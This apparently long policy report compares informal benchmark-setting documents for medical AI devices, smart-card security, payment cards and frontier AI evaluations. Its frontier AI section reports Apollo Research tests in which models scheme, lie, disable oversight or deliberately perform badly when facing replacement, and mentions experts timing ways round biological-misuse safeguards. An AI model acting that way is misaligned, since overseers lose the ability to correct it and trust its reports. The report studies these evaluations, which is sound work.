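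The notified bodies' document keeps much of the 2019 wording. Both documents start from a "process-oriented approach" that includes "all relevant processes and phases of the life cycle". Both cover a list of all roles "directly or indirectly concerned with AI". Both also refer to product-specific competences "(beyond or deviating)", an awkward phrase that looks like a literal translation from German. The main change in form is that statements have become questions, most with references to laws and standards. The notified bodies also added material, including a section on attacks against AI models.

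| | 2019 guideline | ITU paper (2022) | Notified bodies' questionnaire (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | A consultancy, an academic, TÜV SÜD staff, a lawyer and an AI company | Four editors, with contributors from regulators, universities and industry | 33 authors for Team-NB and IG-NB |
| Form | Statements to mark as met or not met | Requirements with checklist items and examples | Questions, most with references |
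| Example with 95% and 97% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Devices that keep learning in use | Extra conditions | In scope | Not "certifiable" without added measures |

Much of the questionnaire's text comes from the 2019 guideline or from a source the two share. The Johner Institute goes further in the November 2026 version of its article, claiming that the questionnaires of IG-NB and Team-NB "are based on" its guidelines. The consultancy benefits from that claim, and comparing the texts can't fully confirm it. Two TÜV SÜD employees helped write the guideline, so some of the shared sentences may have originated with an assessor. There is also no good evidence that the notified bodies drew on the ITU paper. Their reference list contains neither that paper nor the 2019 guideline, so a manufacturer who reads only the questionnaire can't tell that a consultancy and an AI company contributed to its predecessor.

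### Turning existing treatments into a number

Team-NB and IG-NB's questionnaire sets requirements for the maker's processes but none for the product itself, such as a minimum accuracy. However, several of its questions together lead a maker to set a minimum based on the clinical state of the art, meaning the results patients can already get from current treatments and tests.

Suppose a company makes software that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays for doctors in emergency departments. An early question in the questionnaire is whether the maker has listed the alternatives to AI and evaluated their benefit, safety and performance. The company searches the medical literature and finds the results below (all figures in this example are invented). Sensitivity is the share of real fractures that the reader finds, and specificity is the share of unbroken wrists that the reader correctly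 identifies as unbroken.

| How the hospital reads the X-ray | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor alone | 84% | 93% |
| Emergency doctor with software already on the market | 91% | 92% |
| Radiologist, on the same day | 95% | 96% |

Another question is whether the maker has derived its quantitative criteria from the intended use, in line with the state of the art "including available benchmarks". The company chooses the software already on the market as its benchmark. No study can prove that two products are exactly equal, so the company allows a margin of three percentage points and commits to a sensitivity of at least 88% for doctors who use its product. It sets a minimum specificity in the same way, because the product could otherwise meet the sensitivity target by marking nearly every wrist as broken.

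The company then has to show in its clinical evaluation that the device achieves the expected benefit against "predefined acceptance criteria", and that this benefit corresponds to the state of the art. It tests its software on X-rays of 400 fractures, and the doctors find 368 of them, or 92%. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between 89% and 94%. The lower end is above 88%, so the product passes on sensitivity. If the doctors had found 92 of only 100 fractures, the range would be 85% to 96%, and a result of 92% would not be enough.

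Among 200 people with a broken wrist, an emergency doctor working alone would miss 32 fractures, and one using the new software would miss 16.

The choice of benchmark matters far more than the arithmetic, because the product would comfortably meet a benchmark of 84% and fail one of 95%. An assessor might object that patients deserve a radiologist's reading. The company could answer that it intends the software for night shifts, when no radiologist is on duty, so a radiologist isn't a real alternative. Team-NB and IG-NB write that the focus of the assessment "results from the intended use", which helps the company here. A maker can therefore influence the benchmark it has to meet by wording its intended use carefully, and the notified body has to decide whether that wording is honest.

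Johner and Molnar explain in a footnote that the state of the art can require less than the gold standard, the best available reference method, particularly when that method is invasive or very expensive. A CT scan, for example, shows some fractures that an X-ray can't. The company may well have to use CT scans to establish which wrists in its study were broken, but its software doesn't have to find as many fractures as CT does.

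The algorithm's sensitivity target has to be higher than the target for doctors who use it. In the guideline's example, the targets are 97% for the algorithm and 95% for the doctors. If doctors act on 98% of the software's correct marks and never find a fracture that it missed, the combined sensitivity is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%.

According to the Johner Institute, start-ups often train a model, measure its performance and declare that figure as their target, and then fail the clinical evaluation. The institute advises them to derive the target from the intended use and the state of the art, and to compare the product with both classic techniques and other machine learning models.

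The requirements can also rise after a product goes on sale. Team-NB and IG-NB ask how often the maker will check whether its product is still state-of-the-art, so a better competitor should in time raise the requirements for everyone. This differs from the US practice of clearing a new device by comparison with an older one, but it too depends on someone choosing a good comparator. For several of these questions, the notified bodies cite MEDDEV 2.7/1, a non-binding guide to directives that the EU has since repealed. The guide still supports the central step in the assessment eight years after its last revision.

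### A market rule on devices that keep learning

Most of the questionnaire concerns the evidence a maker should bring, but one passage concerns which products can be sold at all. Team-NB and IG-NB write that makers have found it difficult to prove conformity for devices that update their own models in use. Notified bodies therefore do not currently consider such devices "certifiable" unless the maker takes measures to keep the device operating safely within the limits of its original validation.

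The medical device regulation does not itself require the added measures for self-learning devices. It requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as intended, and it leaves open whether a system that keeps learning can meet those requirements. But medical software regularly falls into risk class IIa or higher, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and makers of devices in those classes need a notified body. If notified bodies all take the same view, a self-learning device without the added measures has no legal route to the EU market. Certification is still decided case by case, so a maker can argue for its device, but it would have to argue against the published position of the organisations it could apply to.

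Sound technical reasons support the position. An assessor examines a particular version of a product. If the wrist software keeps learning from each hospital's X-rays, after six months every hospital has a different, untested version. The version at a hospital with many young athletes might become worse at finding fractures in elderly patients. The regulation requires an assessment before sale, and under the questionnaire a change in performance above a certain threshold may require a new one.

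A frozen model can also slowly become less accurate as scanners, patients and treatments change. The notified bodies also ask makers to watch for this drift after sale. A strict policy on devices that keep learning protects patients from untested changes, but it may delay useful corrections.

The approach was more open in 2019, when Johner and Molnar included conditions for continuously learning systems in their guideline. The maker was to consider a way of resetting the system to a known state, and to show with figures that its balance of risk and benefit was better than that of a system that doesn't keep learning. Few makers could have met the second condition easily, but the guideline did give them specific things to prove. In the questionnaire the default answer is no, and the notified bodies don't specify which measures would change it. A maker might let the device learn only within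 fixed limits, test each update automatically against a reference set of X-rays and go back to the old version if performance falls, but it would have to apply to find out whether that is enough.

As an intermediate solution, the US regulator, the FDA, lets a maker describe planned changes in advance and approves the plan along with the product. The Johner Institute reports that in June 2026 the FDA created a device class for image-measuring software that includes such a plan. Under such a plan, the maker develops the algorithm further within agreed limits, which is easier to control than a device that changes by itself in a hospital.

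Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker determined in advance do not require a new conformity assessment. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* calls this a step in the right direction. The law firm found no specific EU guidance on what a plan for such changes should contain, and it expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that leave the device's function and purpose essentially the same. Until the authorities issue that guidance, notified bodies will have to judge these plans as well.

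### What speaks for this arrangement, and where it falls short

In August 2022, when makers were struggling to get certificates under the new regulations, MDCG asked notified bodies to develop common guidance to help makers in the application phase. Team-NB and IG-NB cite that request at the start of their questionnaire. The request gives the questionnaire some public backing, but helping with applications is a smaller matter than deciding that a whole type of device isn't certifiable, and nothing in the questionnaire indicates that MDCG endorsed the result.

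Expertise is a better argument for relying on notified bodies to define good practice. They can compare many clients' files, and MDCG notes that the regulations require their assessors to have at least two years of professional work in areas such as the design, manufacture, testing or use of the device or technology concerned. A committee of officials would find it hard to assemble the same knowledge.

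Notified bodies and their co-authors also worked quickly and had a usable checklist by the end of 2019. According to the Johner Institute, in November 2026 there was still no harmonised standard specifically on machine learning under EU device law, and an international technical specification on risk management for machine-learning devices had come out only that year. Without the informal documents, makers would have spent those seven years guessing, and each notified body would have written its own private list. A public questionnaire at least lets makers, doctors and researchers see the questions and criticise them.

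The questionnaire's main weakness is that it doesn't specify which answers are good enough. Two assessors could ask the wrist company the same question about benchmarks, and one could accept 84% while the other insisted on 91%. The questionnaire is valuable because it makes it likely that a maker has thought about the right subjects, but the required level is left to the assessor's judgement and recorded in files that the public can't read.

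Some questions also rest on little more than the authors' own opinion. Team-NB and IG-NB describe them as references to "best practice from the authors' point of view" and generally support them with laws, standards or guidelines. But the space for references contains only a slash for five of the eight questions on labelling data, and for a question on why the maker didn't use a simpler model that is easier to interpret. These questions are sensible, but if a maker and an assessor disagree about one, neither has a legal text to argue from.

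The Johner Institute similarly complains that the wider field of guidance has too many documents with too few testable requirements, and that some come out of "backrooms without (external) quality assurance". It wants notified bodies, authorities and perhaps MDCG to develop such documents in the open, and invites them to do so by working on its own guideline. The consultancy sells help with these assessments, so the invitation serves its business, but its complaint about testable requirements is fair. In 2019 an auditor could at least mark each statement as met or not met, whereas many of the later questions are only about whether the maker has considered or justified something.

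The questionnaire omits the specific requirements of the AI Act, so it will need another revision before AI duties for medical devices begin in August 2028. Team-NB (2024) announced a "comprehensive revision" to add these requirements. Unless the missing AI standards are published before that revision, notified bodies will again be the first to write down what the law requires of these products.

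## How did cybersecurity set its benchmarks without waiting for formal standards?

Notified bodies for medical devices agreed on which questions to ask, but each assessor still decides which answers are good enough. Laboratories that test smart cards had a similar problem and solved it with a points table. Payment card companies and a German trade association found other ways to write down what counts as adequate security. Such documents matter again because most standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are unfinished.

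### Smart-card laboratories write their own rules

Governments and banks want independent proof that the chip in a passport or payment card can resist attack. Laboratories provide it under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A companion methodology describes how the laboratories look for weaknesses. At the most demanding level, AVA_VAN.5, a product must withstand attackers with "high" attack potential, which roughly means skilled people with plenty of time and money.

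The general method for rating attacks didn't suit smart cards. Merle explains why in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, from the viewpoint of a French test laboratory. Researchers were attacking them intensively, the state of the art was moving extremely quickly, and a powerful attack was not necessarily expensive. Laboratories in two countries could easily have disagreed about whether the same attack required "high" potential.

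The International Security Certification Initiative, an informal group of chip makers, card makers, software developers, test laboratories, certification bodies and service providers, wrote a points table for smart cards. The group tried the table out on standard attacks to give laboratories reference points. A subgroup of SOG-IS, an agreement among European governments to recognise each other's security certificates, later took over the work.

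### How to rate an attack

The current table is in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The laboratory attacks the card and awards points for the effort a real attacker would need, so a higher total means a more secure card. The total combines the points from two phases, identification and exploitation. Identification is developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is repeating it on another card using a script from the first attacker, who might have published it online.

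Suppose a laboratory fires a laser at a new payment chip while the chip encrypts data, and works out a secret key from the faulty results. This example is invented, but the points below are ENISA's.

| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) | Laser attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 | Two months, then four days: 5 + 4 |
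| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 | Expert, then proficient: 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, known to a few individuals 9/not practical | Restricted, then public: 2 + 0 |
| Number of cards | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 | 20 cards, then 3: 1 + 0 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke tools 7/8 | Laser workstation (specialised): 3 + 4 |
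| Open samples (test cards with protections off) | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9, identification only | None: 0 |
| **Total** | | **16 + 10 = 26** |

A card counts as resistant to "high" attack potential if it totals at least 31 points, and to "moderate" potential if it totals 25 to 30. At 26 points, this chip fails AVA_VAN.5, though it could still qualify for the level below. If any step is "not practical" for an attacker, the rating is automatically high.

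The maker then adds random delays to the chip's calculations, which make the laser harder to time. Repeating the attack now takes six weeks, which scores 8 points instead of 4. The laboratory also uses up 50 chips while developing the attack, which scores 2 points instead of 1. The new total is 31, so the chip passes. If the laboratory had used 29 chips instead of 50, the total would have been 30 and the chip would have failed.

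A single point can therefore decide whether a product gets its certificate, and several points depend on judgement. For example, the laboratory must decide whether a person following the script is "proficient" or an "expert". It must explain every value in its report, and the maker can challenge the calculation. If they can't agree, the certification body, which reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, makes the final decision.

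The pass mark of 31 was already in Merle's early version of the table, but the level of security it requires has changed because the definitions behind the points have changed. For example, ENISA treats a tool that costs over €200,000 as bespoke and one between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialised, as a guide. When the price of a tool falls below €200,000, an attack that needs it in both phases loses four points, and a card that used to pass may fail at its next assessment. New attacks also lose points over time, because the time spent inventing them counts only up to a date that the certification bodies agree on. After that date, laboratories treat the attack as already developed.

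Revisions can also favour makers. A laboratory sometimes uses open samples to find weak spots faster. It then calculates the rating with and without them, and normally the lower figure counts. The most closely guarded open samples added 6 points in Merle's version and now add 9, which can raise a card's rating but never lower it. There may be a good reason for the change, such as better protection of the samples, but an outsider would notice it only by comparing the old and new tables.

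ENISA also lists attacks that laboratories must at least consider, from cutting into the chip to measuring its power consumption. To keep evaluations comparable, it suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and a laboratory that departs from this must explain why to the certification body. The method has also spread beyond hardware. Experts at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure digital devices, use it in their work on rating software attacks.

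### From shared papers to EU law

In January 2024 the European Commission adopted the EUCC, the first EU-wide cybersecurity certification scheme, which builds on the Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) took over many of the SOG-IS papers and listed them in an annex as "state-of-the-art documents". Here the phrase has yet another meaning, a type of document that specifies methods, tools or requirements so that assessors evaluate products the same way.

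ENISA (2025) describes how such a document now comes about, in a collection of interviews with the people involved:

1. **Drafting.** Industry experts write or update the text. An industry-led association, the EUCC ISAC, has taken on much of this work. It has about 50 members and is open to companies that certify products under the scheme or are preparing to.
2. **Review.** A subgroup of the European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), which consists of national authorities, examines the draft with the Commission and ENISA.
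3. **Endorsement.** The ECCG gives a favourable opinion, and ENISA publishes the text, still labelled as a draft.
4. **Listing.** The Commission adds the document to the annex by amending the regulation, after a committee of member states has given its opinion. Only then does it become binding.

Once the Commission has listed a document, a laboratory or certification body may depart from it only "in exceptional and duly justified cases". It must send its reasons to the national cybersecurity authority and may not issue a certificate until the authority has decided. If the authority agrees, it informs the ECCG and must take "utmost account" of any opinion the ECCG gives.

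This makes a listed document stricter than a harmonised standard, which a manufacturer may choose not to follow without asking an authority first. Under the EUCC, assessors have less freedom to depart from a paper that began in an informal industry group than from most official European standards.

The European Commission also set rules for products that no listed document covers. At the two highest levels of testing, an assessor can certify such a product only in exceptional cases, and it has to propose an evaluation method to the national authority, which can approve or change it. Under the AI Act, a notified body that assesses a biometric system can decide on the evaluation method by itself.

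Legal status has slowed revision. In February 2024, SOG-IS published the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the text behind the current attack-rating document. ENISA prepared an EU version a year later, and the ECCG endorsed it in March 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) listed that version in December 2025, 22 months after the original was published, although the update mostly clarified rules on access to information. Certifications already under way could continue with the older version.

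Eurosmart's *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)*, a response from the smart-card industry's association, calls the process for updating the annexes cumbersome. The Commission seems to accept part of this criticism, since its 2026 proposal includes a mechanism for maintaining existing schemes, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*.

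ENISA "highly" recommends that laboratories use the latest endorsed drafts on attack potential before they formally apply. It argues that the Common Criteria already require the newest methods for assessing vulnerabilities. This is sensible, since criminals adopt new attacks before the scheme is amended. But it brings an informal benchmark back into a scheme that was supposed to make the benchmarks official.

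### Card companies enforce their standard by contract

Shops and websites were storing millions of card numbers, often badly protected, and few legislators had set detailed rules for protecting them. Visa and Mastercard first ran separate security programmes. In December 2004 the card companies agreed on a common set of rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Two years later American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to maintain it.

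Most countries have no law that requires PCI DSS. It binds shops through a chain of contracts:

1. The card company's rules bind the bank that processes a shop's card payments.
2. The bank's contract obliges the shop to comply with PCI DSS.
3. A large shop undergoes a detailed assessment every year, usually by a Qualified Security Assessor, a company that the council has approved. Under Visa's rules, "large" means more than six million Visa transactions a year. Most smaller shops fill in a questionnaire about themselves.
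4. The bank collects the results and answers to the card company for its shops.

The card companies can charge a shop's bank if the shop breaks the rules, and the bank usually passes the cost on. After hackers stole card data from the American shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks about $13 million. The banks recovered the money from Genesco, which sued Visa in 2013 and denied that it had broken the rules. A shop can also lose the right to accept cards, which few shops would survive.

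PCI DSS is far more specific than the medical device questionnaire. Version 4.0, published in 2022, raised the minimum password length from seven characters to twelve, except on systems that can't support twelve. Assessors can check passwords against that requirement without having to discuss the state of the art with the client.

The council does allow some alternatives. A shop with a genuine technical or business obstacle can use a compensating control, a different safeguard that offers similar protection. Since version 4.0, a shop can also design its own control to meet a requirement's stated objective, and the assessor must then devise a test for it. This second option suits large companies with good security teams, but it brings back the judgement that specific rules were meant to remove.

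The council can change its rules quickly, though shops may take years to comply. In October 2014 researchers at Google published an attack on SSL 3.0, an old method of encrypting web traffic. By April 2015 the council had revised PCI DSS so that SSL and early versions of its successor no longer counted as strong encryption. It gave shops until June 2016 to stop using them, and later extended the deadline to June 2018 because so many systems still depended on them.

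Nevada has gone further and written PCI DSS into law. Since 2010, businesses there that accept payment cards have had to comply with the current version of the standard. The legislature has thus left future changes to a private council whose founders have a commercial interest in them.

### A trade association interprets a statute

Germany's IT Security Act of 2015 required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to protect their IT in line with the state of the art. Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. It requires security appropriate to the risk, "taking into account the state of the art", the cost of the measures and the nature of the data processing. The GDPR gives encryption as an example, but neither law specifies which kind of encryption is good enough or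 how staff should log in.

In 2016, TeleTrusT, a German IT security association whose members include security vendors, consultancies and research institutes, published a guideline on the state of the art in IT security. An English edition followed in 2019, with support from ENISA. The guideline covers technical measures, such as encrypting e-mail and logging in with more than a password, and organisational ones, such as managing security risks.

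A working group of members assesses each technical measure in three steps. It first describes the threat, how the measure counters it, and which aims the measure serves, such as keeping data confidential or systems available. It then answers questions to score how widely experts recognise the measure and how well it has worked in practice. Finally, it plots the two scores on a chart with three zones, which correspond to the levels in the Kalkar judgment.

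A new encryption method that only university researchers have tried would score low on both axes and fall in the zone for science and research. A method that experts have recommended for decades and nearly every company uses would fall in the zone for generally accepted rules of technology. The state of the art lies between these two zones. Measures change zones as they spread, so the working group has to rescore them from time to time.

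The scoring is easy to follow, and a small company can use the result without hiring a consultant. But recognition and use don't prove that a measure works. For years, experts advised companies to make staff change their passwords every few months, and most did. In 2017 NIST recommended against this, partly because people respond by choosing weaker passwords. Until then, a method that scores recognition and use could have rated regular password changes highly. The smart-card table avoids this problem because the laboratory has to attack the actual product.

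The guideline has no legal force. A data protection authority investigating a leak may consult it, and a company can cite it in its defence, but a court is free to disagree with it. It also covers only the state of the art, which is one of the factors in Article 32. A dentist with five employees might reasonably argue that a state-of-the-art measure costs too much for the risk involved, but a hospital group would find that harder to argue.

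### How the routes compare

| | Smart-card documents under the EUCC | PCI DSS | TeleTrusT guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Industry experts, laboratories and certifiers; national authorities endorse | A council founded by five card companies | Members of a trade association |
| Sanction | No certificate | Charges passed on by the bank; loss of card payments | None directly; an authority may fine a company for breaking the law itself |
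| Departing from it | Only with a national authority's approval | With a substitute control that the assessor checks | Free, but the company may have to justify its choice later |
| Speed of revision | 22 months for the latest update to reach the annex | Six months to reject SSL, three more years until the final deadline | New editions whenever the association is ready |
| Openness | Points table is public; detailed attack descriptions are not | Free to read; member organisations comment on drafts | Free to read; members write it |

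Documents backed by stronger sanctions seem to change more slowly. TeleTrusT can publish a new edition at any time because nobody loses a certificate or a contract when it does. When a product's certificate depends on a document, makers need warning of changes, and authorities need a procedure that would survive a legal challenge.

Smart-card assessors have good reason for secrecy, since detailed attack instructions would help criminals. ENISA refers readers who want detailed descriptions and rated examples to the certification bodies. As a result, an outsider can check the arithmetic in a rating but not whether the attack needed an expert.

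The smart-card route is also the only one that produces a number for how hard a product is to break. This method would be difficult to apply to shops that accept cards. A few laboratories can spend months attacking each new chip model, and every chip of that model is nearly identical. There are millions of shops, each with its own systems, so a list of required safeguards is a more practical benchmark for them.

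### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. According to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*, duties to report vulnerabilities began in September 2026 and the remaining duties start in December 2027.

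In February 2025 the European Commission asked for standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act, and the first came out on 18 November 2026. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as general principles for managing security from design to the end of support. More than 30 standards are in preparation, including detailed ones for particular types of product. Poireault (2026) reports in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, started the approval process for 17 of them in August.

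A company that makes an app-controlled door lock, for example, can use the general standard to organise its work, but it still lacks a detailed standard for smart locks. The Act classes such locks as "important" products. Their makers can assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable EU certification scheme. A late standard can therefore force a company to pay for an outside assessment, as with biometric systems under the AI Act.

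In the meantime, makers preparing for the Act can use the Commission's guidance on it and a technical guideline from Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Many companies also use older standards, such as ETSI's for consumer devices and the IEC 62443 series for industrial equipment. None of these documents gives the lock company a presumption of conformity.

An EUCC certificate may give some products a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA's deputy head of certification said in 2025 that the agency was working out the conditions with the Commission and running pilots. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation on smart cards and secure chips, warns makers to "mind the gap". The Act covers the whole product throughout its life, whereas the certificate may cover only part of it, such as the chip in a smart lock but not the phone app. To claim the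 presumption for the full product, the maker has to extend the certification to the missing parts.

Smart-card makers are further ahead because they already have an agreed test method. CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft standard for smart-card platforms under the Act, uses the Common Criteria and the same moderate and high levels of attack potential. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, the approach that laboratories and card makers worked out among themselves will support a presumption of conformity.

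## Who decides what counts as a good evaluation of a frontier AI model?

Smart-card laboratories can use a table to look up how many points a laser attack is worth. Companies that test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have no such table, although EU law is written as if something similar exists. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously.

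The duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of very large-scale harm, such as from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

### How standardised the protocols are

In 2024, the paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* found no quality standards for evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Two years later, there is still no harmonised standard for Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The think tank interface explains that European standards organisations can take years to produce technical standards, which was far too slow for duties due to start in August 2025. Independent experts instead wrote the Code of Practice in about ten months. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the code until a harmonised standard appears.

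Some parts of an evaluation are fairly standardised. Many evaluators run their tests on Inspect, free software that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024. Several developers test their models on the same sets of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft practices for running automated benchmarks. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, has had a standard called AEF-1 since December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the evaluators' work, such as rules on conflicts of interest.

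None of these documents specifies which tests a developer should run for a particular risk, how hard the testers should try, or which result should stop a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trend towards more standardised evaluation but finds that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited. For now, "standardised protocols" in Article 55 mostly means methods that developers and evaluators have copied from each other.

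### How a biology test became expected practice

The human uplift study is a good example of such copying. Researchers give one group an AI model and internet access, give a second group only internet access, and compare how well both do at a task related to building a weapon. The difference in performance is the "uplift" from the model.

Two studies of whether language models help people create biological threats appeared within a week of each other in January 2024. RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and had specialists mark their answers. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. The experts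 used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, because refusals would have hidden the model's capabilities.

Other developers soon ran their own versions. In July 2024, Meta reported a study for its Llama 3 models in which pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The study found no significant uplift either. Amazon used uplift studies in 2025 to decide whether its Nova Premier model exceeded the company's risk thresholds.

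In May 2025, the results of a trial affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to the system card, the safety report issued with the model, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stronger safeguards.

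Two months later, the EU's Code of Practice listed human uplift studies among its examples of evaluation methods, about a year and a half after OpenAI's experiment.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | RAND and OpenAI publish controlled studies |
| July 2024 | Meta reports its own version for Llama 3 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic reports an uplift trial in a system card and strengthens its safeguards |
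| July 2025 | The Code of Practice names uplift studies as an example |
| February 2026 | Researchers publish a larger trial in a real laboratory |

The code doesn't require uplift studies. But Samwald and colleagues require signatories to record why they chose a particular method, and a developer that skipped the study its main rivals had run would need a good reason.

A mention in the code also doesn't settle how to run the study well. Anthropic's figure is a ratio, so it depends heavily on the comparison group. If the people without the model had scored 40% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have meant an uplift of about 1.6 times instead of about 2.5. The developer also chooses the ratio it treats as concerning.

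A more basic problem is that a good written plan doesn't prove that its author could carry it out. The research organisation Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 by having 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The models it used are also now well over a year old.

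Active Site's result makes "state of the art" hard to apply. A laboratory trial measures something closer to the real danger than a written exercise does, so it is arguably now the forefront of research. But a trial takes months, and a developer may release several models in that time. A written exercise is fast enough to inform a release decision, but it may overstate the danger, or understate it if the model is better at practical troubleshooting than at planning.

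### Where the methods come from

#### Developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to write such policies.

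These documents made it normal for a developer to name a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, test models for it at set points, and apply stronger safeguards if a model might have it. This approach became part of public rules in 2025. The code requires its signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, and California requires large developers to publish one.

The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the code, it must define measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it important to define the tiers in advance because this stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a launch. At the time, CSET found that acceptable risk thresholds were "almost universally undefined"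 in the industry. The code therefore demanded more than most companies were doing, though a company can change its framework later if it records how and why.

#### METR and Apollo Research

METR, a Californian non-profit, developed the best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

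METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and *k* = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The 50% threshold is a convention, and a higher one would be better for judging whether a model is reliable.

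Other organisations adopted the measure quickly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 included METR's estimate of a little over two hours in August 2025, and the UK institute has used the same idea for cyberattacks. But the code doesn't name the measure, which is already becoming less precise for the most capable models. In February 2026, METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the range ran from 6 to 98 hours because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A developer that kept using the same test would no longer learn much from it.

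Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly work against their developers. In a typical test, the model receives a goal and then finds information suggesting that its developer plans to replace it or change its aims. Apollo checks whether the model lies, disables oversight or deliberately performs badly. After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, and Anthropic published the advice in the system card for the final model. Under the code, evaluators should now guard against models that deceive them during tests.

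#### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models. One of the institute's measures, how long experts need to break a model's safeguards, resembles the smart-card method. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Unlike the smart-card laboratories, the institute has no pass mark. It also can't certify a model or block its release.

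Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. The two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. CAISI later published comparisons of Chinese and American models, and it wrote the draft practices on benchmarks. A government institute can also use classified knowledge of weapons that a private evaluator doesn't have. But when such knowledge shapes a test, outsiders can't check whether the test is good.

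#### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its technical reports, such as *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describe how member companies test for dangerous abilities. It has also published a classification of biological safety tests. Smaller developers can use these publications to learn what the leading companies do. Those shared practices are close to what the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls best practice. The code's "state of the art" has to go beyond best practice, so agreement among the Forum's members can't be enough to establish it.

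### What the Code of Practice requires

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It may use quicker automated tests during development, but Samwald and colleagues set detailed rules for the evaluations in the full assessment.

The first rule is that an evaluation must be scientifically rigorous. It needs internal validity, which means its result is accurate for the test itself, so the model must not, for example, have seen the answers in training. The evaluation also needs external validity, which means its result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce it. The developer must also give the Commission's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only the flattering ones.

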